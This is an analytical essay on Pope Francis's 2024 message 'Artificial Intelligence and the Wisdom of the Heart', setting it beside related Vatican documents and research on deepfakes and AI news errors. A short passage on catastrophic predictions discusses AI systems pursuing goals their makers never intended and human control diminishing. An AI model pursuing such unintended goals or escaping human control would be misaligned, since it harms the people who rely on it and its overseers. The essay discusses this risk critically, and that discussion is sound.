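# Pope Francis's 2024 World Communications Day Message on Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart

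## What the message is and how it relates to the 2024 World Day of Peace message

On 24 January 2024 Pope Francis published *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for that year's World Day of Social Communications, a day on which the Catholic Church reflects on the media. Francis argues that machines cannot supply the wisdom people need to use them well. He warns that artificial intelligence (AI) can spread convincing falsehoods and narrow the range of views people encounter, and he asks the world's governments to adopt a binding treaty on the technology.

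The Communications Day message was Francis's second on AI in six weeks. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, released the first, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), on 14 December 2023 for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. Francis draws on it for much of the later message's material on law and technology, so the shorter text is hard to judge fairly on its own.

### A yearly message about the media

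The World Day of Social Communications goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met in Rome from 1962 to 1965. In their decree on the media, *Inter Mirifica* (1963), the bishops asked every diocese to set aside one day a year to teach Catholics their responsibilities toward the press, film, radio and television. Catholics were also to pray for the Church's own media work and give money to it. According to *World Communications Day INFO* (2025), an information sheet about the day, this is the only worldwide celebration the Council called for.

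The bishops did not mention a papal message, but Paul VI wrote one for the first celebration, on 7 May 1967, and the 2024 message is the fifty-eighth in the series. In *Church and Social Communication*, Paul VI (1967) praised the press, cinema, radio and television, and looked forward to worldwide satellite broadcasts. He then worried about their effect on people almost overpowered by "a multiplicity of contradictory appeals", and assigned duties to media professionals, parents, teachers, the young, public authorities and audiences. Francis's 2024 message follows the same pattern of praise and then warning, so it would be a mistake to read its balance as a considered verdict on AI in particular.

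Each year the Holy See announces the theme on 29 September and normally publishes the message around 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales, patron saint of writers. That gives bishops' conferences and dioceses several months to prepare material for World Communications Day, which most countries keep on the Sunday before Pentecost (12 May in 2024). The Holy See's announcement includes the phrase "in many countries" because the Second Vatican Council left the choice of day to the bishops.

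### How much authority it has

The Communications Day message is official papal teaching, and the Holy See printed it in its gazette, the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (volume 116, 2024, pages 261–266). But a message is one of the lighter kinds of papal document. EWTN, an American Catholic broadcaster, ranks messages in the lowest of its categories, together with homilies and audience talks. *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025), from the Spanish Catholic news site InfoVaticana, orders the upper ranks differently but also places messages near the bottom. Both rank messages well below encyclicals, the formal teaching letters that belong to a pope's ordinary teaching authority and carry significant doctrinal weight, according to Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*.

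Special messages rank low among papal documents, but they belong to the most common class, which Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* treats as a good guide to a pope's pastoral priorities. According to InfoVaticana, when a pope repeats settled doctrine in a homily, that passage has the authority of the doctrine, whatever the homily's own rank. The same is probably true of messages.

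If so, different sentences of the Communications Day message call for different treatment. The statement that human beings are creatures of God is old teaching, and a Catholic would accept it as such. Francis also says that "machine learning" (the branch of AI in which engineers fit a system's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules) is a more correct term than "artificial intelligence". A Catholic computer scientist could disagree with that without committing a sin.

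An annual message is not a legal instrument, so nothing in the text binds a state, and Francis's call for a treaty is a request. The Holy See can sign treaties, however, because international law recognises it as a legal person.

### The text from beginning to end

The message has a short introduction and four headed parts, the last of which ends by giving the reader a choice that serves as a fifth part. In the introduction, Francis observes that AI is changing the world of information for everyone, not only professionals, and that most people cannot follow how the new systems work. He then asks how people can remain fully human and steer the change toward something good.

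Francis first tells readers to set aside catastrophic predictions, because he thinks they numb people. He draws on Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher who wrote about technology and humanity in the 1920s in his *Letters from Lake Como*. Guardini wanted people to enter the process of change openly while staying alert to whatever in it was destructive, rather than refuse the new world to save a beautiful old one. He held that technical and political problems can be solved only by starting "from our humanity". Francis concludes that reflection on AI has to begin with the human heart, which in the Bible is the place of freedom and decision. He says people need wisdom of the heart, his name for the virtue of integrating the whole with its parts and decisions with their consequences.

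Under the heading "Opportunity and danger", Francis says that people cannot get such wisdom from machines. He places AI in a long line of human tools. The first artefacts extended the arm, the media extended speech, and the new machines support thinking. People can abuse any of these tools if they try to seize by their own effort what they should receive as a gift. Francis says AI can open up the written knowledge of past ages and let people talk across languages. It can also produce deepfakes, the fabricated images and recordings that have targeted him too, and "cognitive pollution", his term for false narratives that people believe and pass on as true. In the same section he appeals for a treaty to regulate AI, and he ends by warning that regulation is not enough.

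"Growth in humanity" describes what is lost when data replaces reality. Francis fears that people will reduce individuals to data and experience to isolated cases, and that "echo chambers", where users meet only views like their own, will leave them vulnerable to commercial and political interests. He contrasts this with reporting on the ground, recalling the journalists who were injured or killed so that others could see what they had seen. He accepts AI in the newsroom on condition that it supports such reporting and does not eliminate it.

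Francis then asks eleven questions and answers none of them. Some are about work and fairness, such as how to protect the dignity of media workers and how to give developing countries access to a costly, energy-hungry technology. Most are about platforms and sources. He asks how platforms can be made to work with one another, how the companies that run them can accept responsibility for content and advertising as editors do, what criteria search engines use to raise or bury a person or an opinion, and how a viewer can tell whether a video shows an event or simulates it. These are good questions, more specific than anything else in the text, and legislators were already considering several of them. Francis does not indicate which he thinks are most urgent or who should settle them.

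Francis closes with a choice between becoming "fodder for algorithms" and nourishing the heart with freedom. He associates the first with new castes based on access to information, and the second with a society in which everyone takes part in the development of thought. He insists that the outcome is open. His last sentence differs slightly between languages. In English, wisdom will help to put AI systems "at the service of" a fully human communication. The Italian text, which the diocese of Udine circulated as *Messaggio Papa Francesco GMCS 2024*, uses *allineare*, "to align", which is also AI researchers' term for making a system's behaviour fit human intentions. The Italian sentence also has a clause, missing from the English, about wisdom passing through pure hearts and making friends of God and prophets. It is unclear whether Francis meant *allineare* in the technical sense, but that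 clause suggests he was thinking about people at least as much as about software.

### The messages of 2021 to 2023

In a footnote, Francis ties the Communications Day message to the three before it. In *Come and See*, Francis (2021) urged communicators to go and meet people where they are. In *Listening with the ear of the heart*, Francis (2022) called listening a condition for genuine dialogue. In *Speaking with the heart*, Francis (2023) turned to speech and explained that it was the heart that had moved people to go, see and listen. The heart had therefore been a theme of the series for two years when Francis applied it to AI in January 2024.

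The 2021 message matters most for what Francis later wrote about journalism. He complained that a crisis in publishing was producing news made at desks and on social networks, by people who never went "hitting the streets". He thanked journalists who risk their lives, noted how easily anyone can manipulate images, and maintained that nothing fully replaces seeing things in person. Three years later he repeated nearly all of this, and added that newsrooms already losing contact with the world through lack of money might now lose it through automation as well. His case for first-hand reporting is stronger because it does not depend on any forecast about AI, but this part of the message therefore contains rather little about AI itself.

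After Francis's death, his successor, Leo XIV (2026), also addressed AI in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, beginning with the face and voice as marks of each person's identity. USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) reports that he also warned against treating AI as an all-knowing "friend".

### The Peace Day message

The pope also writes a message each year for the World Day of Peace, which falls on 1 January. Francis signed the 2024 message, the fifty-seventh, on 8 December 2023. He addressed it to "God's People", to the nations, to heads of state and government, to the leaders of religions and civil society, and to all men and women. It is much longer than the Communications Day message and has eight numbered sections.

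Francis begins by saying that science, a product of God-given intelligence, can serve peace but can also put human survival at risk. He argues in the section on promise and risk that technology is never neutral, because the choices of those who design and direct it carry values. He prefers to speak of "forms of intelligence" in the plural, because each system imitates only some functions of the human mind and because its effects depend on its owners' aims and where they use it, as well as on its design. He doesn't think it is enough to trust developers to behave well, and he wants bodies that examine ethical problems and protect the people affected.

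In the third section, on machines that learn, Francis describes hallucination, the tendency of text-generating systems to produce plausible but unfounded statements, and connects it with disinformation and distrust of the media. He then lists limits of algorithms. They produce statistical approximations, they can reproduce the prejudices of the settings their data come from, and as they grow more complex, it becomes harder to learn why they gave a particular result.

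Francis's "burning issues" are decisions about people. An AI system might determine whether someone deserves a mortgage, a job or political asylum, or estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again, and a systematic error would recur across thousands of cases. He objects to social credit systems, which rank citizens by their conduct, and fears that automation at work will enrich a few and impoverish many. The sixth section concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He demands meaningful human oversight of these weapons because no machine can be a morally responsible subject. In the last two sections, he asks schools to teach critical thinking about AI and states to adopt a treaty.

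### What Francis kept, dropped and added

On the day the message was released, Merlo (2024), in *Pope's Communications Day message* for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, called the themes of the two messages closely linked. Her summary includes Francis's wish to see AI regulated but omits the treaty, which is some indication that the Holy See's own journalists did not see the treaty as the new message's main point.

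Francis carries over three points from the Peace Day message almost unchanged. He quotes his earlier appeal for a treaty, with a footnote. He repeats that algorithms, like "every other product of human intelligence and skill", are not neutral, but omits the earlier explanation that human choices, made under social and cultural influence, shape what researchers build. He also still refuses to reduce a person to data, though his focus shifts from citizens who are surveilled or given a score that follows them around to people whose stories disappear into statistics.

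The communications message leaves out much of what the peace message covered. It doesn't discuss weapons, credit, asylum or criminal risk, and it mentions war only as something that reporters cover and propagandists lie about. Francis also narrows his concern for labour to workers in information and communication. Most of these differences follow from the occasion, since the message is about the media.

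The January message's omission of hallucination is harder to explain. Francis had described the problem clearly in December and linked it to distrust of the news. In January, writing about journalism, he gives only fakes as examples of AI-made falsehood, and comes closest to unintended error in a phrase about gathering "unverified data". Yet a reporter using a chatbot could run into a made-up quotation in a draft on any working day, without anyone intending to deceive.

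In the Communications Day message, Francis adds discussion of the heart, reporters and platforms. He mentions the heart once in the Peace Day message, remarking that a technology of war could make it "artificial", but does not develop the idea. In the Communications Day message, the heart is the starting point. The questions about search engines, platforms' liability and AI's energy consumption are also new.

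The change of starting point affects who is asked to act. The Peace Day message is addressed to heads of state among others, so Francis can assign duties in it. He says that when systems manipulate people's choices, their producers, their deployers and government authorities should bear clear legal responsibility. The Communications Day message is addressed to "brothers and sisters". It begins with the reader's inner life, and the subject of nearly every demand is "we". This suits a day originally meant to teach Catholics their own responsibilities, but *Inter Mirifica* (1963) did that while also giving audiences, parents, journalists, producers and public authorities each their own obligations. Francis's "we" covers a teenager with a phone, the owner of a search engine and a minister drafting a law, and apart from the appeal for a treaty he seldom distinguishes what each of them should do.

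## Wisdom of the heart and the claim that machines cannot have it

Francis uses "heart" in the biblical sense, which is broader than the everyday English sense of feeling as opposed to thought. For him the heart is the place of freedom and decision, includes emotions, desires and dreams, and is where a person meets God. So when he writes that reflection on AI must begin with the heart, he means that people should start from the centre that decides what to do with both their feelings and their calculations, not that they should feel more and calculate less.

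This centre has wisdom of the heart when it works well. Francis calls this wisdom a virtue, which in Catholic usage means a settled disposition to act well. It joins the whole with its parts, decisions with their consequences, nobility with vulnerability, past with future, and the individual with the community. He also calls it a gift of the Holy Spirit that lets people look at things "with God's eyes". His biblical references suggest how it can be both a virtue, which people practise, and a gift, which they receive. Wisdom comes to those who seek it, who take advice, and who have the "docile and listening heart" that King Solomon asked God for. People can prepare for it, but they cannot produce it by effort alone. It also takes time, and Francis says it grows between generations and in people who accept their own weakness.

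Wisdom of the heart differs from information, intelligence and feeling, as a newsroom case shows. An editor has an accurate report of an assault in a small town, including the victim's name, the date and the charge. These facts are information. Intelligence lets the editor work out that neighbours would recognise the victim from the street alone. The editor may also feel pity, or excitement at a good story, but neither feeling settles whether to print the name. Even a well-informed, clever and compassionate editor might print it. Wisdom, in Francis's sense, means using all of this to make the decision, knowing that the victim will have to live with it and the editor will have to answer for it.

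Francis later connected this idea to Greek philosophy when he addressed the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, in June 2024. According to Vatican News (2024), he told them that human beings can decide in their hearts because they are capable of wisdom, which he linked both to listening to Scripture and to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek word for practical intelligence. For Aristotle, a person with *phronesis* sees what to do in a particular case that no general rule settles in advance. Someone with no religious belief can accept this part of what Francis means.

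### Guardini at Lake Como

Francis takes his attitude to new technology from Romano Guardini, who wrote his letters from Lake Como between 1923 and 1925. In a passage quoted by the Jesuit magazine America, Guardini describes a landscape in which everything came together in one clear melody, until he noticed a factory smokestack beside the bell tower "and everything fell apart". He was used to factories in Germany and had even begun to see something great in the world they belonged to, but in Italy he saw what they were replacing.

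Guardini still accepted the new world. In *Man and Technique*, an extract from the letters, he writes that he knows what he gives up by accepting it, unlike people who switch quickly and notice no loss. His acceptance comes from "a knowing heart". He refuses both to cling to the old world and to dream up a new one without the damage of the real one. People have to transform what is actually coming, and he writes in *Letters from Lake Como* that they can do so only if they accept it honestly "and yet with incorruptible hearts remain aware" of what is destructive in it. The English text of the Communications Day message has "with openness but also with sensitivity" here. Probably by an accident of translation, it omits the word "hearts", which would have tied Guardini to Francis's theme.

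Guardini's ideas are hard to apply to particular decisions. He thought, as Veritas Journal's *Guardini on the Loss of the Old Plane* quotes him, that only a new human attitude could master technical forces, and that the effort had to start where the technical process starts. For AI, that might mean that people who feel the loss should work in the laboratories and newsrooms. But they might struggle to tell what is inhumane in a new technology from what is merely unfamiliar, since Guardini himself found smokestacks terrible at Como and tolerable at home. Francis needs something more definite than an attitude, and he finds it in a claim about what machines lack.

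### The argument in steps

Francis does not set out a formal argument, but his remarks amount to one:

1. Machines store and correlate data far better than people do.
2. Only people can make sense of data.
3. Wisdom belongs to a being that is free and vulnerable and has bonds with other people and with God.
4. So people cannot seek wisdom from machines.

Premise 1 is empirical and nobody disputes it, though Francis's word "limitlessly" is too strong for machines with finite memory. Whether premise 2 is empirical depends on what "making sense of data" means. If it means drawing correct new conclusions from the data, the premise is empirical, and a machine could refute it by doing so. If it means grasping why the data matter in somebody's life, the premise is a philosophical claim about minds that no test score will refute.

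Premise 3 holds partly by definition. Francis defines wisdom of the heart as the virtue by which people integrate their own past, their vulnerability and their place in a community, so anything that has none of these cannot have that wisdom. The part about God and the Holy Spirit is theological. Francis gives non-believers no reason to accept it, and he hardly needs to in a message addressed to "brothers and sisters". He also assumes that no machine is vulnerable or has bonds with anyone, which is an empirical question.

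Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that a machine cannot have wisdom, but Francis concludes that people cannot seek it from one. Books have no hearts either, yet one paragraph earlier he refers his readers to Proverbs and the Book of Wisdom. He would presumably answer that those books carry the wisdom of their human authors and of God. But a language model, the kind of AI that writes answers to questions, learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including Proverbs, and Francis says that AI can open up the written knowledge of past ages. If a reader can take wise advice from a book, it is unclear why the same advice should be worthless when a machine passes it on. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that nobody becomes wise by collecting verdicts, whether from a machine or a book.

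### An editor and a language model

Suppose the editor gives the file on the assault to a language model, which recommends leaving the name out. Its stated reasons are that the town is small, the victim has not agreed, and readers don't need the name. The editor had already reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. What has the editor done that the model has not?

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* offers an answer. Two Vatican departments issued this doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence in January 2025, with Francis's approval. It relies on a distinction from his G7 address between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference, while human beings also decide, which means acting freely and accepting the consequences. The Vatican holds that only a human being is a moral agent of that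 kind. The victim can telephone the editor the next morning and ask why. The editor can feel ashamed, apologise or resign, whereas the model has nothing to lose by writing an apology on request.

The difference, then, is in the editor's relation to the act, which the wording of the verdict doesn't show. This makes it hard to use the argument to settle who should make such decisions. A heart in the biblical sense, free and able to decide, makes wisdom possible but doesn't guarantee it. A second editor with such a heart could use it badly and print the victim's name to sell papers, and the victim would have been better off with the model's verdict.

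The case for leaving the decision with a person has to rest on responsibility, and the Vatican's argument is stronger here. People who follow a machine's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. An editor might treat the model's recommendation like a colleague's memo, check it against what the reporter heard in the town, and then decide. Nothing in the Communications Day message counts against that. An editor who forwards the recommendation without reading it will get an equally good verdict on this occasion, but will have exercised no wisdom and will still carry all of the blame if the decision goes wrong.

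### Do only people make sense of data?

Francis supports his second premise by arguing that "artificial intelligence" has displaced the more correct term, "machine learning", and that the word "intelligence" can mislead. The first claim is wrong. A program that searches through chess moves, or applies rules that a programmer wrote, belongs to AI without learning anything. The term "artificial intelligence" is not new either. The Vatican recounts that John McCarthy organised the workshop that launched the field under that name in 1956. McCarthy defined the problem only as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

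Francis had been more accurate in the Peace Day message, where he treated AI "based on machine learning techniques" as one kind among others. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes his warning about the word "intelligence" but omits his preferred replacement. The omission was sensible, and "learning" would have been no improvement anyway, since it also describes something people do.

AI systems' discoveries in mathematics are a bigger problem for the premise that only people can make sense of data. In 2022 Google DeepMind's system AlphaTensor found new ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it needed 47 multiplications, while the best previous method, known since 1969, needed 49. In December 2023, a few weeks before the Communications Day message, the same company published FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes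 programs and the best-scoring ones become the starting point for new attempts. A cap set is a collection of points of which no three lie on a line, and FunSearch built a larger one in eight dimensions than any mathematician had found. Neither result could be found just by correlating existing data, and other people can check both. If making sense of data means reaching new and correct conclusions, AI systems were already doing it when Francis wrote, and the premise is false.

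A defender of Francis can fall back on the other meaning and say that these machines produced results without understanding anything. Functionalists deny that a machine that produces such results must lack understanding. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. To understand a theorem is to be in a state that lets one prove, apply and explain it and notice when someone misstates it, and that connects in the right way with one's other states. On this view, a machine with such a state understands the theorem, whatever it is made of.

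The Vatican replies that performing a function is not the same as understanding. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body included, and that a test of outputs leaves out emotion, creativity and the moral and religious sense. Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes reason, the step-by-step search for truth, from intellect, the inward grasp of it. On this account, a machine that finds a proof has at most done something like the search, and nobody has grasped the result until a mathematician reads it. A footnote in *Antiqua et Nova* extends the point to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. The Vatican maintains that even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature".

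Part of this reply does not count against the functional view. The Vatican illustrates that view with the Turing Test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, and objects that the test ignores how the machine generates its responses. Many functionalists make the same objection. A machine that looked up every reply in an enormous list would pass the test, but they would deny that it understands because its internal organisation is wrong. The Vatican also warns that too close a comparison between people and AI may lead people to value one another by the work they can do. That may happen, but a theory of what minds are does not settle what people are worth, so someone who thinks a machine understands algebra can consistently hold that an unconscious patient has full human dignity.

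A philosophical disagreement remains, which the mathematical discoveries do not settle. If no performance could ever amount to understanding, then no discovery refutes the Vatican, but the Vatican also has no basis for predicting what machines will fail to do. It sometimes makes such predictions anyway. It writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", where "currently" turns a principle into a forecast. It also describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming", but finding a shortcut that mathematicians had missed for fifty years is a fair example of what most people would call creative thought.

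In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on the human person in the time of AI, Leo XIV (2026) restates the position with more caution about the facts. He does not cover AI comprehensively because authoritative contributions already exist, and a footnote lists the Communications Day message among them. He warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of them, because they create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" and do not design every detail. He then says flatly that AI systems feel no joy or pain and "do not understand what they produce", since they lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

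These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile. If the internal workings of the systems are still unknown, nobody has examined them and found that they lack understanding, so Leo XIV's confidence must come from his view of what a person is. However, he does more than Francis to explain why vulnerability should matter to wisdom. He argues that people can discover a new wisdom precisely in illness, rejection and failure, and that having met their own limits lets them recognise the dignity of others. An editor who was once harmed by a news story knows something about the victim's position, though a language model trained on ten thousand victims' accounts may describe it better. Leo and a functionalist would disagree about whether the editor has a different kind of knowledge or the same knowledge acquired by a different route, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them.

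### The heart in *Dilexit Nos* and *Antiqua et Nova*

*Dilexit Nos* (Francis, 2024), an encyclical on the love of the heart of Jesus published nine months after the Communications Day message, discusses the heart at much greater length than an annual message could. None of its 227 notes cites the message, and Francis credits many of the first chapter's reflections to unpublished writings by the late Jesuit Diego Fares, so the link is one of theme. Francis cites Homer's *Iliad*, where thoughts and feelings both come from the heart, and Plato, for whom he says the heart united reason and instinct. He complains that most philosophers have preferred to write about reason, will or freedom. He describes the heart as the core of the entire person, body as well as soul. He also draws on Guardini again, this time on his writing about Stavrogin, a Dostoevsky character who has a cold mind and no heart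 and so can't come close to anyone, including himself.

In one of the chapter's two passages on algorithms, Francis says they have shown that people's thoughts and wills are more uniform than anyone had supposed, and therefore easy to predict and manipulate. He adds, "That is not the case with the heart." This claim is bolder than anything in the message, and it is difficult to defend because he also holds that decisions have their source in the heart. If an algorithm can predict what people will decide, it can predict at least some of what comes from the heart. Francis might say that the predictable decisions are the ones people make without consulting their hearts, but then he needs an independent way to identify those decisions.

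The other passage is better. Francis writes that no algorithm will capture the nostalgia of remembering how we first used a fork to seal the edges of the pies we helped our mothers or grandmothers make. A language model can write a touching paragraph about the fork, but it never had the experience. For readers who think this matters, the example explains the heart more quickly than the definition does, while readers who don't probably won't be persuaded by either.

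The phrase "wisdom of the heart" entered a doctrinal text in January 2025 with *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican presents as a response to Francis's call for such wisdom. *Antiqua et Nova* builds much of its closing section, "True Wisdom", from his sentences. It repeats that people need a spiritual way of viewing reality, that they cannot seek this wisdom from machines, and that the Holy Spirit enables them to see how things connect. It also adds a test that is not in the Communications Day message. It measures a person's perfection by charity, not knowledge, and our humanity by how we use AI to include the weakest, an idea from Francis's Peace Day message. This test makes wisdom easier for others to recognise. A newsroom, for example, could at least ask whether its use of AI has been good for the victims it writes about.

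*Antiqua et Nova* also shortens Francis's definition when quoting it. It keeps the whole and its parts, and decisions and their consequences, but leaves out vulnerability, the past and future, and membership of a community, which are the things a machine most obviously lacks. Relating parts to a whole is closer to what machines do well, and elsewhere in the note the Vatican praises AI for integrating data from many fields and modelling complex systems. The claim about machines is therefore harder to defend from the shortened definition than from the original.

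### Catastrophic predictions

Francis advises readers to set aside catastrophic predictions before he discusses the heart. He does not say which predictions he means or claim that they are false. He objects that they numb people but gives no evidence for this, and fear stirs some people to act while it paralyses others. A prediction that numbs people may also be correct.

Six weeks earlier Francis had written that scientific and technical advances offer options that "may pose a risk to our survival". He was discussing technology in general, not AI in particular, so he does not flatly contradict himself. His real objection is probably to fatalism. The Communications Day message ends by insisting that the outcome "is not pre-determined", and someone certain of disaster has no reason to work on a treaty. On this reading, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent and tries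 to lower it is doing what Francis asks. But the sentence he wrote doesn't make that clear, and a hurried reader could easily take it as permission to ignore the researcher.

A year later the Vatican was more careful. The section on warfare in *Antiqua et Nova* reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk", meaning that the technology could threaten the survival of entire regions or of humanity itself, and says this danger "demands serious attention". But its "more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people will misuse AI, and it cites past atrocities as grounds for the worry.

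Misuse may well have been the more immediate danger in January 2025, but that does not make it the graver one. Past atrocities are evidence of what people do with power, but they are little evidence of how machines more capable than people would behave. The Vatican also approaches existential risk through autonomous weapons, as a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. Many of the researchers who worry about extinction are thinking of a different case, in which a system pursues a goal its makers never intended and no malicious person is involved. The Vatican comes close to this case elsewhere in the note, where it warns that human control may diminish as AI models become better at learning independently, but it does not connect that warning with survival.

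Francis's own argument would have let him connect machines' lack of wisdom to some of the catastrophic predictions about AI. If machines cannot have wisdom but keep becoming more capable, then people are building powerful systems with no conscience of their own to restrain them, which is close to what those predictions are about.

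## Deepfakes, disinformation and the loss of independent sources

Francis focuses on people who use machines to mislead one another and says little about machines that might act against people. He calls social media the "first wave" of AI and treats generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, as a second level and a "qualitative leap". This is wrong as history, since AI research is decades older than social media, but it is a fair description of how most people first met AI. The two levels do differ, because software that ranks posts affects who sees a story, while generative software can also write the story and produce the photograph.

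Francis says this leads to cognitive pollution, echo chambers, groupthink and "a collective editorial dereliction of duty". He adds that what a person has witnessed "dissolves in a flurry of statistical data".

Much of this predates generative AI. A footnote cites *The truth will set you free* (Francis, 2018), the message on fake news for an earlier Communications Day. That message defines fake news as false information meant to deceive and manipulate. Francis argued that fake news works by mimicking real news and by playing on prejudice, anxiety and anger, and that it lasts because many people live in "homogeneous digital environments" where no other source contradicts it. The 2018 message already connected lies with the loss of independent sources, and it explained the connection more clearly than the 2024 message does.

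### Three harms with different causes

Francis's 2018 definition required an intent to deceive, but in 2024 he counts a false story as cognitive pollution whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The newer definition suits AI better, but his examples are still all deliberate fakes, and the text lumps together harms that have little in common.

A forger who clones a bishop's voice to ask for money intends to deceive, while a chatbot that invents a quotation misleads its user without anyone intending it. If everyone in a town gets their news from one chatbot, they have lost something even if all its answers are true, because nobody there is in a position to notice a false one. The police can look for the forger and engineers can reduce the chatbot's error rate, but neither helps the town, which needs a second, independent source of news, such as a newspaper.

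A year later, the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* distinguished deception from error. It describes AI hallucinations as unintentional, but hard to prevent because imitating what humans make is central to how AI works. It calls deliberate manipulation "even more troubling". That ranking is right for individual acts, since a lie is worse than a mistake. But a popular assistant answers far more questions than forgers make videos, so mistakes could still do more damage in total.

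### Hard cases

Francis says that simulation technology has its uses but "becomes perverse when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality". His 2018 message helps explain why he mentions others. In it, he describes truth as something a person can lean on and says that an argument built on undeniable facts is not truthful if someone uses it to hurt another person.

In March 2023, a picture of Francis in a long white puffer jacket, made with the image generator Midjourney, fooled many people. Its maker meant it as a joke. Francis may have had it in mind when he wrote that he too had been a target. The picture gave those who believed it a false idea of what the pope wore, a slight distortion of reality that probably did little to their relationship with him. Francis's test, whether a simulation distorts our relationships with others and with reality, doesn't account for the degree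 of distortion. The test also has to consider how the picture was shared, because it deceived nobody who knew where it came from and misled people only when others reposted it without saying so.

A bishop who speaks only Italian might let a company clone his voice so that parishioners in Manila can hear his homily in Tagalog. Francis describes an audio deepfake as making someone appear to say "things which that person never said". The homily fits that description because the bishop never spoke the Tagalog words. By the test, it is harmless if the translation is faithful and the parishioners know how it was made. It also helps people talk across languages, a use of AI that Francis praises. The test gives the better answer here. If the software mistranslates a sentence, however, the parishioners will hear the mistake in a voice they trust.

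Labelled satire also passes, because viewers who know that a video is a joke don't come to believe something false. But satire can lose its label when it is repeated elsewhere. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, describes one case. Google's Gemini, asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, presented material from a comic segment on Radio France as fact, including a lewd joke.

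The inaccurate news summary is the hardest case. A reader who believes it is as badly off as the victim of a forgery, but nobody has been impersonated, and "perverse" is an odd word for a mistake. Francis worries about instruments "in the wrong hands", yet here both the company and the reader may be conscientious. His test identifies bad results fairly well, but it doesn't measure how bad they are or establish who is responsible.

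### Spotting deepfakes, and believing them

Francis calls deepfakes "perfectly plausible", but some are much easier to spot than others. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people online a mixture of real faces and faces from one of five image generators. Before any training, participants judging one image at a time were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, between 75% and 82% with images from GPT-5, and almost 90% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guessing would have made them right half the time. Faces from the newer systems were easier to identify as fake, probably because they looked too polished.

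Training helped in most conditions. People who studied the specific flaws in GPT-5's images improved their accuracy from 82% to 94%, and among the 342 participants who came back five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. But when people judged single images from Stable Diffusion, general advice about fakes lowered their accuracy from 88% to 81%. Schools that teach children to spot deepfakes therefore have to keep updating their lessons.

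These numbers probably overstate how well people detect fakes in everyday life. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through a phone, and the researchers used the generators' direct output, whereas a forger can make fifty pictures and post the best one. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) summarises earlier, less encouraging research in which accuracy often stays close to chance and brief training brings only modest gains. People also overestimate their own skill and do considerably worse than specialised detection software, according to the research reviewed in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026).

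Deepfakes can do harm even when viewers are told they are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was fake. The three experiments were small, but they count against the idea that a label makes a deepfake harmless, whether it was made as comedy or to deceive.

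People can also stop believing what is real. The Vatican warns in *Antiqua et Nova* that deepfakes lead people "to question everything", and two studies offer some support for this. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) found that hearing participants classified 88.0% of audiovisual clips correctly, compared with 76.4% for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, mainly because the second group judged authentic clips to be fake. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a British sample a fake video of Barack Obama. It left more people unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Neither study establishes the Vatican's claim that deepfakes are dismantling "the foundational trust on which societies are built". Vaccari and Chadwick measured trust only a few minutes after participants watched one video.

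Popes remain convenient targets for deepfakes because their faces are widely known and many people will do what they say. In September 2025 the Vatican's communication department was struggling to contain a large number of fake images and videos of Leo XIV, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholics must respond to AI threat to authentic, human communication, Vatican says* (2025).

### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

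The EBU and BBC study is the largest on machine error in news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same thirty questions. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and judged that 45% had at least one significant problem. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in one answer, although he had died in April.

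The 45% counts answers with significant problems of any kind, not just false ones. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20%, and missing context 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, and without it the overall rate would be about 34%. The questions also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave them more chances to cite it wrongly. The graders worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, and nobody graded search results or human summaries for comparison. On the BBC's own questions, the rate had already fallen from 51% to 37% since a first round published in February 2025.

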